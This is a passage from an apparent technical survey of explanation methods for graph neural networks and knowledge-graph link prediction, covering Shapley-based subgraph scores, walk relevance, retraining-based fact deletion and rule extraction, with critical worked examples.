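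The edge values separate dp from the other six edges, and the signs of the interactions divide those six into two triangles. Only the node values show that the triangles share a weak point, because x gets more than three times the credit of any other node. Someone who can block payments between accounts needs the first row, while someone who can close accounts needs the second.

The pairwise regression in the previous section gave 0.44 and −0.06 for the same pairs of edges. It weighted every subset of edges equally, whereas the Shapley index gives each subset size the same total weight. The signs agree, but the regression makes redundancy look much weaker because few subsets contain four particular edges.

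GNNShap, which *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) describes and compares with other explainers, also uses edges as players. It first drops edges that carry no message to the target, then estimates Shapley values from sampled sets of the remaining edges.

### Scoring a subgraph as one player

A common way to get a subgraph from node scores is to take the highest-scoring nodes. In the bow tie, this could select x, a and c, which do not form a triangle. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, avoid this by treating the candidate subgraph as a single player and each node outside it as a separate player. Their method, SubgraphX, then searches for the subgraph with the highest Shapley value. The following values assume that absent nodes are removed from the graph.

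| Nodes in the subgraph | Sum of their separate values | Value as one player |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| a, b | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| x, a | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| x, a, c | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| x, a, b | 0.73 | 1 |

The last two subgraphs have equal totals when their parts are scored separately and added up. When the triangle is treated as one player, it gets all the credit, because it produces a positive answer whichever other nodes are present and no triangle can exist without x. The triangle xcd also scores 1, but SubgraphX returns only one subgraph.

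SubgraphX searches the connected subgraphs with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go.

1. Start with the whole graph. Each possible move removes one node and keeps the largest connected piece of what remains.
2. Choose the move with the highest value of $Q + \lambda R\,\sqrt{\sum C}\,/\,(1 + C)$. Here $Q$ is the average score of the final subgraphs reached through this move so far, $R$ is the score of the subgraph it leads to, $C$ is the number of times the search has chosen it, and the sum counts all choices at this point.
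3. Stop when the subgraph is small enough, score it, and update $Q$ and $C$ for every move on the way.
4. Repeat, and return the best of the final subgraphs.

The second term in step 2 shrinks as $C$ grows, so the search tries neglected moves early and returns to promising ones later. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 rounds. To estimate each score, they sampled 100 coalitions (sets of other players) and averaged the change in the model's output when the subgraph joined. This average equals the Shapley value only if the sampling draws every coalition size equally often.

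Yuan and colleagues compared running time per molecule and necessity on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. They measured necessity by how much the predicted probability fell when the explanation was removed.

| Method | Time | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, without sampling | over 10 hours | not available |
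| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

The explanations from SubgraphX were much more necessary than those from the mask methods. Yuan and colleagues attribute the elevenfold speed-up over the second row to restricting the players to nodes within $L$ steps of the subgraph, where $L$ is the number of GNN layers. But the slower version also drew 1,000 coalitions per score instead of 100, which could explain most of the speed-up by itself.

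SubgraphX sets the features of absent nodes to zero and leaves their edges in place, rather than deleting the nodes, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure. The triangle rule ignores features, so every subgraph of the bow tie would score zero.

### Restricting credit to connected groups

A coalition may consist of nodes far apart in the graph. In 1977, Myerson proposed a value for games in which players can cooperate only if links connect them. With $\mathcal{C}(T)$ for the connected pieces of the coalition $T$, he replaced $F$ by

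$$F_E(T) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{C}(T)} F(R)$$

and took the Shapley value of the new game. Two nodes in different pieces can no longer earn anything together. In the bow tie the Myerson and Shapley values are the same, since both triangles contain x and so always belong to one piece.

The restriction can also assign credit that the model's behaviour does not support. Suppose a seventh node, q, links one corner of a triangle to one corner of another, and the triangles have no other connection. The rule returns 1 for any coalition that contains a triangle, so q never affects the answer. In Myerson's game, the two triangles without q are separate pieces worth 1 each, for a total of 2, and adding q merges them into one piece worth 1. The Myerson value of q is therefore −1/7, while its Shapley value is 0. Each of the other six nodes gets 4/21 instead of 1/6.

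GStarX, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, uses another value for games on graphs, which Hamiache and Navarro proposed. It repeatedly gives each connected coalition $S$ a fraction $\tau$ of the surplus it creates with each neighbour $j$:

$$F^{*}(S) = F(S) + \tau \sum_{j}\big[F(S \cup j) - F(S) - F(j)\big].$$

A disconnected coalition gets the sum of the worths of its connected pieces. The process converges, and the final worth of each single node is its score. In the bow tie, the pair x and a gets $\tau$ in the first round, because adding b completes a triangle. In the second round, x gains $\tau$ times that amount from each of its four neighbours, for a total of $4\tau^2$. Since a, b, c and d have only two such neighbours each, they get $2\tau^2$, while p still has nothing. Credit thus spreads one step per round, much like messages in a GNN.

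Zhang and colleagues give the example of a positive film review with the phrases "good-natured" and "not a bad way". The Shapley value of "good" includes coalitions that contain "not" but lack "bad", where the model may respond to "not good". GStarX omits these coalitions because no edge joins "not" and "good". Its normalised score for "good" was 0.115, compared with 0.037 for GraphSVX, a method based on Shapley values. The higher score matches how people read the sentence. But a graph classifier pools all nodes before it predicts, so it can combine words that no edge joins. When it does, GStarX leaves out part of the model's behaviour.

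GStarX averaged 0.573 over six datasets on a harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency, and SubgraphX averaged 0.557. GStarX did better on four of the six and was more than twice as fast. Each method's score was its best over eight explanation sizes.

One result for a MUTAG molecule depends on the sign convention. GStarX marked only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. The probability of "mutagenic" rose by 0.234 when the model received only those atoms, and by 0.143 when it received the complete nitro groups. Zhang and colleagues subtract the new probability from the old without taking the absolute value, so the larger rise counts as a better score, and they conclude that the oxygen atoms alone are enough for the GNN's prediction. Under the definition of Fid- that takes the absolute value, the complete nitro groups would score better.

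*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extends Myerson's idea to pairs. Its explainer, MAGE, computes an interaction score for every pair of nodes, using only connected coalitions. It then selects several connected groups of nodes whose internal scores have the largest total, positive or negative, so it can also mark a structure that lowers the model's confidence. The paper reports up to 27.55% higher explanation accuracy than the best competing method.

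However, the groups cannot share nodes, which is a problem for the bow tie because its two triangles share one. MAGE's pair scores are 7/30 within a triangle and −1/10 across triangles. If positive and negative scores have equal weight, the groups xab and cd total 0.47, while a single group of all five nodes totals 0.50. MAGE would therefore merge the triangles, even though its pair scores distinguish them.

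### Exact interactions from the reach of messages

Pair scores also cannot show that three edges work only as a triple, because a function made of single and pair terms could have the same scores. Möbius interactions go further and assign a number to every set of players:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,F(T).$$

The interaction $m(S)$ is the part of the output that appears only when every member of $S$ is present. The interactions of all subsets of the players add up to the output. With edges as players, the bow tie has only three nonzero interactions: 1 for the triangle xab, 1 for the triangle xcd, and −1 for all six edges together. Their sum expresses "xab or xcd", where the −1 corrects for counting both triangles. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members, so the edge xa gets 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

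Muschalik and colleagues' method, GraphSHAP-IQ, uses the structure of the GNN to rule out most of these interactions. Its players are the nodes of a graph whose label the model predicts, and an absent node keeps its edges but takes the graph's average features. In a GNN with $\ell$ layers, a set of nodes that doesn't fit inside any node's $\ell$-hop neighbourhood has no interaction in any node's representation. If pooling and the output layer are both linear, the set has no interaction in the output either.

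GraphSHAP-IQ runs the model once for each set that does fit. The number of runs is at most

$$\sum_{i \in N} 2^{|\mathcal{N}_i|},$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the $\ell$-hop neighbourhood of node $i$. For a ring of 30 nodes and a two-layer GNN, each neighbourhood has five nodes, and 481 runs are enough. Hubs remove this advantage. In the bow tie, one layer requires 40 of the 64 possible runs, and two layers require all 64, because everything is within two steps of x.

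GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs instead of about a billion for one mutagenic molecule of 30 atoms. Over a whole dataset of such molecules, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of roughly 100,000 for GNNs with one layer, 10,000 with two and 100 with three. Many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 runs for GNNs with one or two layers.

For the mutagenic molecule, the bonds of the nitro groups contributed most through the joint effects of their atoms, and the nitrogen atom alone contributed less. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction was among all six atoms of the ring.

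To test the linearity condition, Muschalik and colleagues trained one GNN with a linear output layer and another with a small neural network in its place. The two models had similar accuracy, but the second had interactions between nodes that no single neighbourhood contains. They point out that many methods based on Shapley values implicitly assume such interactions are negligible.

SubgraphX has this problem even with a linear output layer. Two nodes can interact if both lie within $L$ steps of some third node, so they may be up to $2L$ steps apart. With one layer, for example, two nodes that are two steps apart interact if a shared neighbour sums their features and applies a ReLU. SubgraphX limits the players to nodes within $L$ steps of the subgraph, so it misses interactions with more distant nodes when it explains the label of a whole graph.

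The results of GraphSHAP-IQ are exact only for its chosen way of masking, which replaces a node's features with an average. In BA-2Motifs every node has the same features, so masking changes nothing and every interaction is zero, even if the GNN classifies the graphs perfectly. The method explains the model's raw scores rather than the probabilities computed from them, because probabilities do not add up in the same way.

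Another way to get exact values is to change the model. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) restricts a GNN to polynomial operations. Aumann-Shapley values add up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. For $L$ polynomial blocks, this sum is exact with $2^{L-1}$ evaluation points, or four for three blocks. The values are for nodes and features, not relations, and the approach cannot explain an already trained GNN. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) instead computes Shapley values and interactions from a surrogate, which reintroduces the fitting error discussed in the previous section.

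### Grouping edges before scoring them

In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) also criticize single-edge scores, but they don't use game theory. Their explainer, SeeExplainer, first divides the nodes into groups called granular balls.

1. Choose the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres, and assign every other node by breadth-first search from the centres.
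2. Try to split each group in two, around its two nodes with the most neighbours. Accept the split if the ratios of edges to nodes in the two halves add up to more than the ratio in the original group. Repeat until no split qualifies.
3. Remove each group, and each edge between groups, and record how far the model's output falls.
4. Keep every group and edge whose removal has a larger effect than the average effect of deleting one edge.

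Suppose step 1 uses two centres, x and d, for the bow tie. The groups can then be {x, a, b} and {c, d, p}. Neither group qualifies for a split. Deleting any one edge has no effect, so the threshold is zero. Removing the first group turns the answer negative and removing the second does not, so SeeExplainer returns the triangle xab. It could not have kept both triangles as separate groups, since each node belongs to only one group.

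Chen and colleagues measured fidelity as Fid+ minus Fid-. SeeExplainer came first in all 20 combinations of ten datasets and two architectures. On MUTAG with a GIN, it scored 64.2%, against 41.3% for GraphLIME, the next best. Its smallest lead was on DHFR, another set of molecules, with a GCN, where it scored 55.3% against 54.4% for Eig-Search, a method that selects important edges. The comparison did not include SubgraphX or any other method based on Shapley values.

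The other methods had to produce explanations of five prescribed sizes, which left out between 50% and 90% of the graph. SeeExplainer determines the size of its own explanations, and its score was almost identical at all five settings. Chen and colleagues present this as stability, but it also means the methods were not compared at equal explanation sizes. Size matters for this metric because the whole bow tie would get a perfect score.

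The evidence that SeeExplainer captures joint effects is also weak. Chen and colleagues interpret an effect above the threshold as a sign of synergy. But if each edge in a group of five independently contributes the average amount, removing the group has five times the average effect without any synergy. The groups depend only on the graph, so they stay the same whatever the model has learned.

They also tested the two parts of the explanation separately. On MUTAG with a GIN, the groups alone scored 16.1% and the edges between groups alone scored 11.5%, far less in total than the full explanation's 64.2%. The full explanation's score exceeded the two parts' combined score in 11 of the 20 cases. But a test for interaction must also add the empty explanation's score to the full score, as the second difference does. Under this metric, the empty explanation's score is negative whenever the model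 is less confident on an empty graph, and leaving it out then overstates the joint effect.

### Dividing the output among walks

Edges can also share credit because one message travels over several of them in turn. For example, suppose a path of three nodes, 1-2-3, has the features 1, 2 and 3, and no node has an edge to itself. In each of two layers, every node replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values. After the first layer, node 2 has the value 1 + 3 = 4. After the second, node 1 has the value 4, which is the output to explain.

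Two walks lead to node 1 in two steps. The walk 1→2→1 carries the feature 1 and the walk 3→2→1 carries the feature 3, so the output divides into 1 and 3. With weights on the two edges, the output is

$$f = w_{12}^2 \cdot 1 + w_{12}w_{23} \cdot 3.$$

Scores for single edges do not divide it as cleanly.

| Score | Edge 12 | Edge 23 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when deleted alone | 4 | 3 | 7 |
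| Gradient times weight | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Deleting the edges one at a time counts the walk 3→2→1 twice, because deleting either edge destroys it. The gradient also counts the walk 1→2→1 twice, because that walk uses edge 12 in both layers. The Shapley values add up to the right total, but they don't show that 3 of the 4 units need both edges.

Node 2's own feature never reaches node 1 in two steps, so a method that masks features gives node 2 no credit. But both walks pass through node 2, and removing it would reduce the output to zero.

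Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, extend this decomposition to trained GNNs. A walk, as *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) defines it, is an ordered sequence of nodes with one node for each layer, starting at the input. Schnake and colleagues prove that the output of a GNN with $T$ layers is a sum over collections of $T$ edges, with repeats allowed, provided that its layers are piecewise linear and doubling their input doubles their output. ReLU layers without biases meet this condition. The share of a collection $B$ is

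$$R_B = \frac{1}{\alpha_B!}\,\frac{\partial^T f}{\partial \lambda_{1} \cdots \partial \lambda_{T}}\,\lambda_{1}\cdots\lambda_{T},$$

where $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_T$ are the weights of its edges and $\alpha_B!$ corrects for repeats. In the example, using the edge 12 twice gives ½ × 2 = 1, and using both edges gives 3. Each collection's share is the sum over the walks that use exactly those edges, so scores for walks contain more detail.

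High-order derivatives are hard to compute for large networks and noisy in deep ones. The practical method, GNN-LRP, therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, and a parameter $\gamma$ can give extra weight to positive contributions. In the example, the output of 4 goes entirely to node 2 and then splits into 1 and 3.

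The two calculations differ once the network has biases. Suppose node 2 subtracts 2 from its sum in the first layer and applies a ReLU, so that the output is 2. The derivatives still assign 1 and 3 to the walks, for a total of 4. LRP divides the output of 2 in the same proportion, giving them 0.5 and 1.5. But deleting the edge 23 reduces the output to zero, a fall of 2, while the only walk through that edge has a relevance of 1.5. A walk's relevance is a share of the output and doesn't predict the effect of a deletion.

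To test the scores, Schnake and colleagues added nodes to an empty graph in the order set by an explanation and averaged the model's output over the steps. At each step they chose the node that most increased the total relevance of the walks inside the graph so far, so the test used the joint scores. On synthetic graphs with a GIN, GNN-LRP scored 3.92, GNNExplainer 3.81 and a random order 1.39. On a sentence-sentiment model, GNNExplainer scored slightly higher than GNN-LRP, 20.23 to 20.05. In the reverse test, where they removed nodes while trying to keep the output stable, GNN-LRP was best or joint best on every model.

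GNN-LRP needs a forward and a backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. Without self-loops, the bow tie has 14 walks of one step, 38 of two steps and 98 of three. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) finds the most relevant walks in polynomial time by adapting the max-product algorithm, which finds the most likely configuration of a probabilistic model without listing every configuration. The search is exact for walks between single neurons and approximate for walks between nodes, each of which has many neurons. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* uses message passing to score subgraphs instead of individual walks.

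### Crediting message flows by removing them

In *FlowX*, Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) treat each message flow (a "walk" in GNN-LRP) as a player in a Shapley game. They object to GNN-LRP because it builds on gradients multiplied by inputs. Such scores can fail a basic check of whether the explanation changes when random values replace the model's learned parameters.

"Relational Local Explanations for Graph-Structured Data" uses a traffic jam at a crossing to show why scoring edges is not enough. Cars arrive from two roads and leave by two others, and all four roads are busy. From scores for individual roads, a planner cannot work out which way the cars from a given road continue, and so cannot decide where to build an overpass.

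The same example shows why flows are difficult to treat as players. A Shapley value requires removing one player at a time, but flows can't be removed individually from a GNN. Removing a layer edge, meaning one edge in one layer, removes every flow that uses it. Four flows pass through the crossing, one for each combination of an entrance and an exit. Keeping any three of them requires all four layer edges, which also keeps the fourth flow. A three-layer GNN on the bow tie has 42 layer edges for 98 flows.

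FlowX therefore removes layer edges in random orders and uses the resulting changes in output to estimate each flow's contribution. A training stage then adjusts these initial scores towards either necessary or sufficient explanations, depending on what the user wants. Gui and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for both kinds of explanation, but the trained scores are no longer Shapley values, so they are not guaranteed to add up to the model's output.

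## How are predicted links explained, and when can the explanation be a rule?

Most of the explainers described so far remove or weaken part of the input and run the trained model again. For many models that predict missing links, deleting an edge this way does not change the prediction, even if the model could not have learned to make it without that edge.

The data for these models is usually a knowledge graph, a set of facts of the form (head, relation, tail), such as (Barack Obama, born in, Honolulu). The heads and tails are nodes, or entities, and each fact is a directed edge labelled with its relation. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, so link prediction tries to fill the gaps. Given (Barack Obama, nationality, ?), a model ranks every entity as a possible tail. The most common models learn an embedding, a list of numbers, for each entity and each relation. DistMult, one of the simplest,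 scores a fact by multiplying the three embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$s(h, r, t) = \sum_k h_k\, r_k\, t_k.$$

Training adjusts the numbers so that known facts score higher than other combinations.

### Deleting a fact before training

After training, the score depends only on the three embeddings. Suppose the model learned that Obama is American from the fact that he was born in Honolulu. Deleting that fact from the graph after training changes neither the embeddings nor the score. The same is true of every other fact in the graph, so Fid+ would be zero for all of them. A fact affects the score only through training, so testing its influence requires deleting it from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the predictions. The resulting explanation is about the training as well as the trained model.

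Retraining for every candidate fact is too slow on a large graph. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, therefore estimate the result. Their method, CRIAGE, considers facts that share the target's tail and assumes that losing one of them changes only that tail's embedding. For DistMult, let $z$ be the entry-by-entry product of the target's head and relation embeddings, and $z'$ the same product for the deleted fact. If the model gives the deleted fact a probability of $q$, the target's score falls by approximately

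$$(1 - q)\; z^\top \big(H + q(1-q)\, z' z'^\top\big)^{-1} z'.$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the tail's embedding, and measures how strongly the training data constrains that embedding. A deleted fact gets a high estimate if it pulled the tail's embedding in a direction that also raised the target's score. The factor $1 - q$ is small when the model already gives the deleted fact a probability close to 1, because such a fact barely pulls on the embedding at the end of training.

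To test the estimate, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took ten random targets in each of two small graphs, deleted the candidate facts one at a time and retrained the model after each deletion. The rank correlation between the estimated and true effects was 0.94 on one graph and 0.99 on the other, where 1 means identical rankings. Ranking the facts by the model's confidence in them gave correlations of about zero. A standard influence function, which lets all the embeddings change, reached 0.99 on both graphs but ran out of memory on much larger graphs.

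CRIAGE can also search for a false fact to add. On YAGO3-10, a graph with over a million training facts, DistMult ranked the correct entity first for 37% of test facts. This share fell to 26.9% after retraining with false facts chosen by the CRIAGE variants, compared with 34.9% for random false facts. This is evidence that the estimate finds influential additions in a large graph, though explanations usually require finding influential deletions.

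### Deleting several facts at once

Link predictions often have redundant support, like the two triangles of the bow tie. A model may be able to infer Obama's nationality from either his presidency or his membership of the US Congress, so deleting only one of these facts may not change the prediction. *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) introduces Kelpie, which is designed to find sets of facts that explain a prediction.

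1. Take the training facts about the head and keep the 20 whose other entity is closest to the predicted tail in the graph.
2. Choose a candidate set of these facts. Add a new entity to the trained model and learn its embedding from all the head's facts except the candidates, while every other embedding stays fixed.
3. Learn another new embedding from all the head's facts. The difference between the tail's ranks under the two embeddings is the estimated effect of the candidate set.
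4. Try single facts, then pairs, and so on up to four facts. Return the first set whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, usually five ranks.

Learning one embedding takes much less compute than retraining the whole model. The comparison in step 3 also cancels some of the random variation between training runs. But Kelpie leaves out how a deletion changes the embeddings of other entities, which full retraining would include.

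Among sets of the same size, Kelpie first tries those whose facts have the highest average effect when deleted one at a time. Rossi and colleagues found that this average usually predicts the effect of deleting the whole set. It predicts poorly for sets of perfectly redundant facts, because deleting any one of them alone has no effect. With this ordering, Kelpie needed dozens or hundreds of new embeddings per explanation, whereas a standard sampling method for Shapley values needed hundreds of thousands.

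The prediction that the town of Penarth is in Wales shows why an explanation may need several facts. The single-fact methods marked the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, but retraining without it did not change the prediction. Kelpie also marked the facts that Penarth is in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan. After retraining without any of the three, the model no longer made the prediction.

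### What retraining showed

Rossi and colleagues applied this test to 100 correct predictions at a time. They deleted the facts in all 100 explanations, retrained the model and counted how many of the predictions it no longer ranked first. The results below are for ComplEx, which extends DistMult to complex numbers so it can represent directional relations. Data Poisoning, an earlier method, shifts the head's embedding to lower the target's score and selects the training fact whose score falls most.

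| Method | Facts per explanation | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 2.3 to 3.8 on average | 85 | 59 | 91 | 98 | 96 |
| Kelpie, one fact only | 1 | 58 | 44 | 68 | 70 | 87 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 54 | 34 | 80 | 75 | 81 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 5 |

Kelpie's explanations were necessary for most of the predictions, and its advantage came mainly from deleting more facts. When each explanation was limited to one fact, Kelpie and Data Poisoning did about equally well. The extra facts did matter, though. When Rossi and colleagues left out a random part of each longer explanation, the explanations for ComplEx lost 39% to 62% of their effect.

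CRIAGE's low numbers are surprising given how well it predicted changes in score. A likely reason is its choice of candidates, such as facts with "USA" as their tail. There may be thousands of these, and deleting one hardly changes the embedding. CRIAGE can rank such tiny effects correctly without finding a fact that changes the prediction.

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, repeated the comparison with ComplEx on FB15k-237, using 50 predictions that the model had ranked first. After retraining, 28% of the predictions Kelpie explained had lost first place, compared with 59% in the original test. The small samples can't explain so large a gap. The training settings may have differed, and deleting 100 explanations together may have more effect than deleting them separately. Training starts from random numbers, so retraining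 can change a prediction even when the data stays the same. A convincing test therefore also needs a control run with nothing deleted.

In the new comparison, Kelpie used 3.92 facts per explanation. Data Poisoning changed 20% of the predictions with one fact each, and Kelpie changed 22% when limited to one fact. Lonardi and colleagues argue that a longer explanation with a larger effect is not simply better than a shorter one. They recommend reporting length and effect together, and calling one explanation better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one.

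They also criticise the mean reciprocal rank, a common measure that averages 1 divided by the rank of each correct answer. Suppose two correct answers both rank second. If deleting the facts one method selects moves both to third, the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If deleting the facts another method selects moves only one of them, to fourth, the mean falls to 0.38. The answers lose two places in total either way, but the first method gets the better score. The average change in rank treats the two methods equally, but one extreme case can dominate it. In the comparison on FB15k-237, a single prediction accounted for most of CRIAGE's average.

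Sufficiency is harder to test than necessity because a model trained on the explanation alone would have too few facts to learn meaningful embeddings. Kelpie instead copies the facts to ten other entities and checks whether the model then makes the same prediction for them. For example, adding the false fact that Xi Jinping is president of the USA might make the model predict that he is American. With ComplEx, 83% to 95% of such predictions switched on four of the datasets, and 38% switched on FB15k-237.

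This test measures whether a reason transfers to other entities, which is not quite the same as whether it was enough for the original entity. The test also limits explanations to facts about the head. Lonardi and colleagues give the example of predicting that Paris is in Europe from a chain of facts: Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. Kelpie can return only the first fact, because the others do not involve Paris.

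### Paths between the two entities

*PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains links predicted by a GNN using paths, which show the whole chain of connections between the two nodes. A GNN computes its representations from the graph when it makes a prediction, so deleting or masking an edge can change the output without retraining. PaGE-Link learns an edge mask much as GNNExplainer does, but its loss also favours edges on short paths between the two nodes. For a recommended product, a path might lead from the customer to an earlier purchase and from there to another product with the same feature.

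Zhang and colleagues report that PaGE-Link improved the AUC by 9% to 35% on citation and recommendation graphs, and that participants in a human evaluation preferred its explanations in 78.79% of responses. This preference is evidence that the explanations are plausible. People find a connected path easier to follow than scattered edges, but a GNN can also use information that never travels between the two nodes. For example, it could recommend a product only because the product has many buyers, and a path would then misrepresent the reason.

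*Interaction Embeddings for Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) also explains predicted facts by paths and measures a path's reliability by counting similar structures elsewhere in the graph. Rossi and colleagues object that this approach relies on the graph's structure rather than the model's behaviour; a pattern may be common in the graph without having influenced the model.

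*LinkLogic* (2024) notes that researchers do not agree on how to compare such methods, and introduces a benchmark of family relationships from the knowledge graph Freebase. Anyone can check the reasons for these relationships, such as siblings having the same parent. However, unless the prediction model is known to use those reasons, scoring a method on whether it finds them measures only how plausible its explanations are.

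### From a path to a rule

A path names particular entities, whereas a rule can replace them with variables. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for patterns that connected the target to its most influential fact in more than 90% of cases. One of the patterns they found on YAGO3-10 was

$$\text{isMarriedTo}(a, c) \wedge \text{hasChild}(c, b) \Rightarrow \text{hasChild}(a, b).$$

The variable $c$ appears twice, so the person who is married to $a$ must also be the parent of $b$. Neither a single edge nor two separate edge scores can express this condition. The rules also revealed a mistake by ConvE, a deeper embedding model, which tended to infer that a place in one area is also in the neighbouring area.

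*Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023) points out that rules containing only variables miss associations with particular entities. For example, an embedding model may have learned that people with US nationality speak English, but a rule can express this only if it names both the USA and English. The paper also describes how pairs of inverse relations made embedding models look more accurate than they were. If a graph contains the fact that "feline" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "cat", a rule that swaps the two terms is enough to predict that "cat" is a hyponym of "feline". This helps explain why Kelpie's sufficient explanations for ComplEx on WN18, which contains such pairs, always consisted of a single fact.

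### Fitting a rule to nearby predictions

CRIAGE's rules summarise many predictions. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, look for a rule that explains one. A deep relational machine is a neural network whose inputs are logical features, each of which is either true or false for a given example. Their illustration is a classic puzzle about trains travelling east or west. One feature is true if the train has a short car, and another is true if it has a closed car:

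$$F_1(x) \leftarrow \text{HasCar}(x, y), \text{Short}(y) \qquad F_2(x) \leftarrow \text{HasCar}(x, y), \text{Closed}(y).$$

The explanation is a rule such as "a train goes east if $F_1$ and $F_2$ are true". The method finds the rule by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples and uses background knowledge to define the terms.

The rule must also match the network's predictions on similar examples. Two examples are neighbours if at most $k$ of their features differ. For an example that the network assigns to class $c$, let $E^+$ be the neighbours that the network also assigns to $c$, and $E^-$ the neighbours that it assigns to another class. A rule is locally consistent if it gives class $c$ to every member of $E^+$ and to no member of $E^-$. Suppose one eastbound train has short, closed and long cars and its only neighbour has short and closed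 cars. If the network predicts "east" for both, the rule "short and closed" is locally consistent, but "short, closed and long" is not, because the neighbour has no long car.

A perfectly consistent rule may not exist, so Srinivasan and colleagues define fidelity as the share of neighbours on which the rule and the network agree. With $k = 5$, average fidelity on seven datasets of chemical compounds ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. The rules used only one to three features on average, though the networks had thousands of inputs. But the rules had little to fit, because the neighbourhoods contained only 3 to 19 training examples on average. Fidelity was 0.99 on the dataset with the smallest neighbourhoods and 0.87 on the one with the largest. The search also chose each rule for its agreement with the same neighbours used to measure fidelity.

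With so few neighbours, several rules often fit equally well. To choose between them, Srinivasan and colleagues asked a chemist which concepts were most relevant to each problem. The chemist's answers changed the selected explanation in up to 82% of cases. The method uses these preferences only to break ties between rules with equal fidelity, so they affect how plausible the explanation is without making it less faithful to the network.

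Building a rule from ready-made features can also make it too general. Srinivasan and colleagues start from a rule for trains with a car that is both short and closed, and rewrite it using two features, one for having a short car and one for having a closed car. A train with a short open car and a long closed car satisfies both features, but none of its cars is both short and closed. To keep the original meaning, the network would need a single feature that applies both conditions to the same car.

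LIME-Aleph, by Rabold, Schmid and colleagues, explains image classifiers with relational rules. LIME first selects the important parts of an image. LIME-Aleph then records spatial relations between them, such as one block standing on another, and creates altered images in which some relations no longer hold. The classifier labels these images, and Aleph, an inductive logic programming system, finds rules that separate the two classes. A rule can express that one block must be on top of another, which a list of important image parts cannot. Like the rules for deep relational machines, these rules describe the classifier only as far as the sampled examples allow.

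### Rules that match the network on every input

For some GNNs, one can derive rules that are guaranteed to match the network. The rules are written in Datalog, a simple logical language in which a rule has a body of conditions and a head that follows from them. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) defines $T_r(D)$ as the set of facts that a rule $r$ derives from a set of facts $D$. For every way of replacing the rule's variables with entities from $D$, the resulting head is in $T_r(D)$ if $D$ satisfies the whole resulting body. A Datalog program $P$ is a finite set of such rules, and $T_P(D)$ contains everything that its rules derive from $D$ in one round.

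The theorem covers monotonic max-sum GNNs, which combine messages by taking sums or maxima. Their weights on features and messages cannot be negative, and their activation functions never decrease. For every such network $\mathcal{N}$, one can compute a Datalog program $P$ with

$$\mathcal{N}(D) = T_P(D) \quad \text{for every set of facts } D.$$

A one-layer example shows how this works. Suppose a GNN marks an account as suspicious if its total score is at least 1. The account gets 0.5 if it is new and 0.6 for each flagged account that it pays. Neither being new nor paying one flagged account is enough alone, but the two together give 1.1, and paying two flagged accounts gives 1.2. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules:

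$$\text{New}(x) \wedge \text{Pays}(x,y) \wedge \text{Flagged}(y) \rightarrow \text{Suspicious}(x)$$

$$\text{Pays}(x,y) \wedge \text{Flagged}(y) \wedge \text{Pays}(x,z) \wedge \text{Flagged}(z) \wedge y \neq z \rightarrow \text{Suspicious}(x)$$

An account that pays five flagged accounts scores at least 3, but the second rule already covers it, so the program needs no extra rule. This is why a finite program can match a network that adds up any number of messages.

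One can explain a single prediction by finding a rule that derives it and filling in the variables. The resulting facts are strictly sufficient, even if facts elsewhere in the graph can be added as well as deleted. They may not be necessary, because another rule, or the same rule with different accounts, may derive the same prediction. The whole program lists these alternatives, so it can express an "or" that a single set of edges cannot.

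However, a monotonic network cannot learn exceptions, because it must keep every prediction it makes when more facts are added to the graph. It could not learn Schlichtkrull and colleagues' task of deciding whether one colour of edge is more common than another, since adding edges of the other colour can reverse the answer. The triangle rule is monotonic, but no network of this kind is equivalent to it, because message passing cannot reliably detect triangles.

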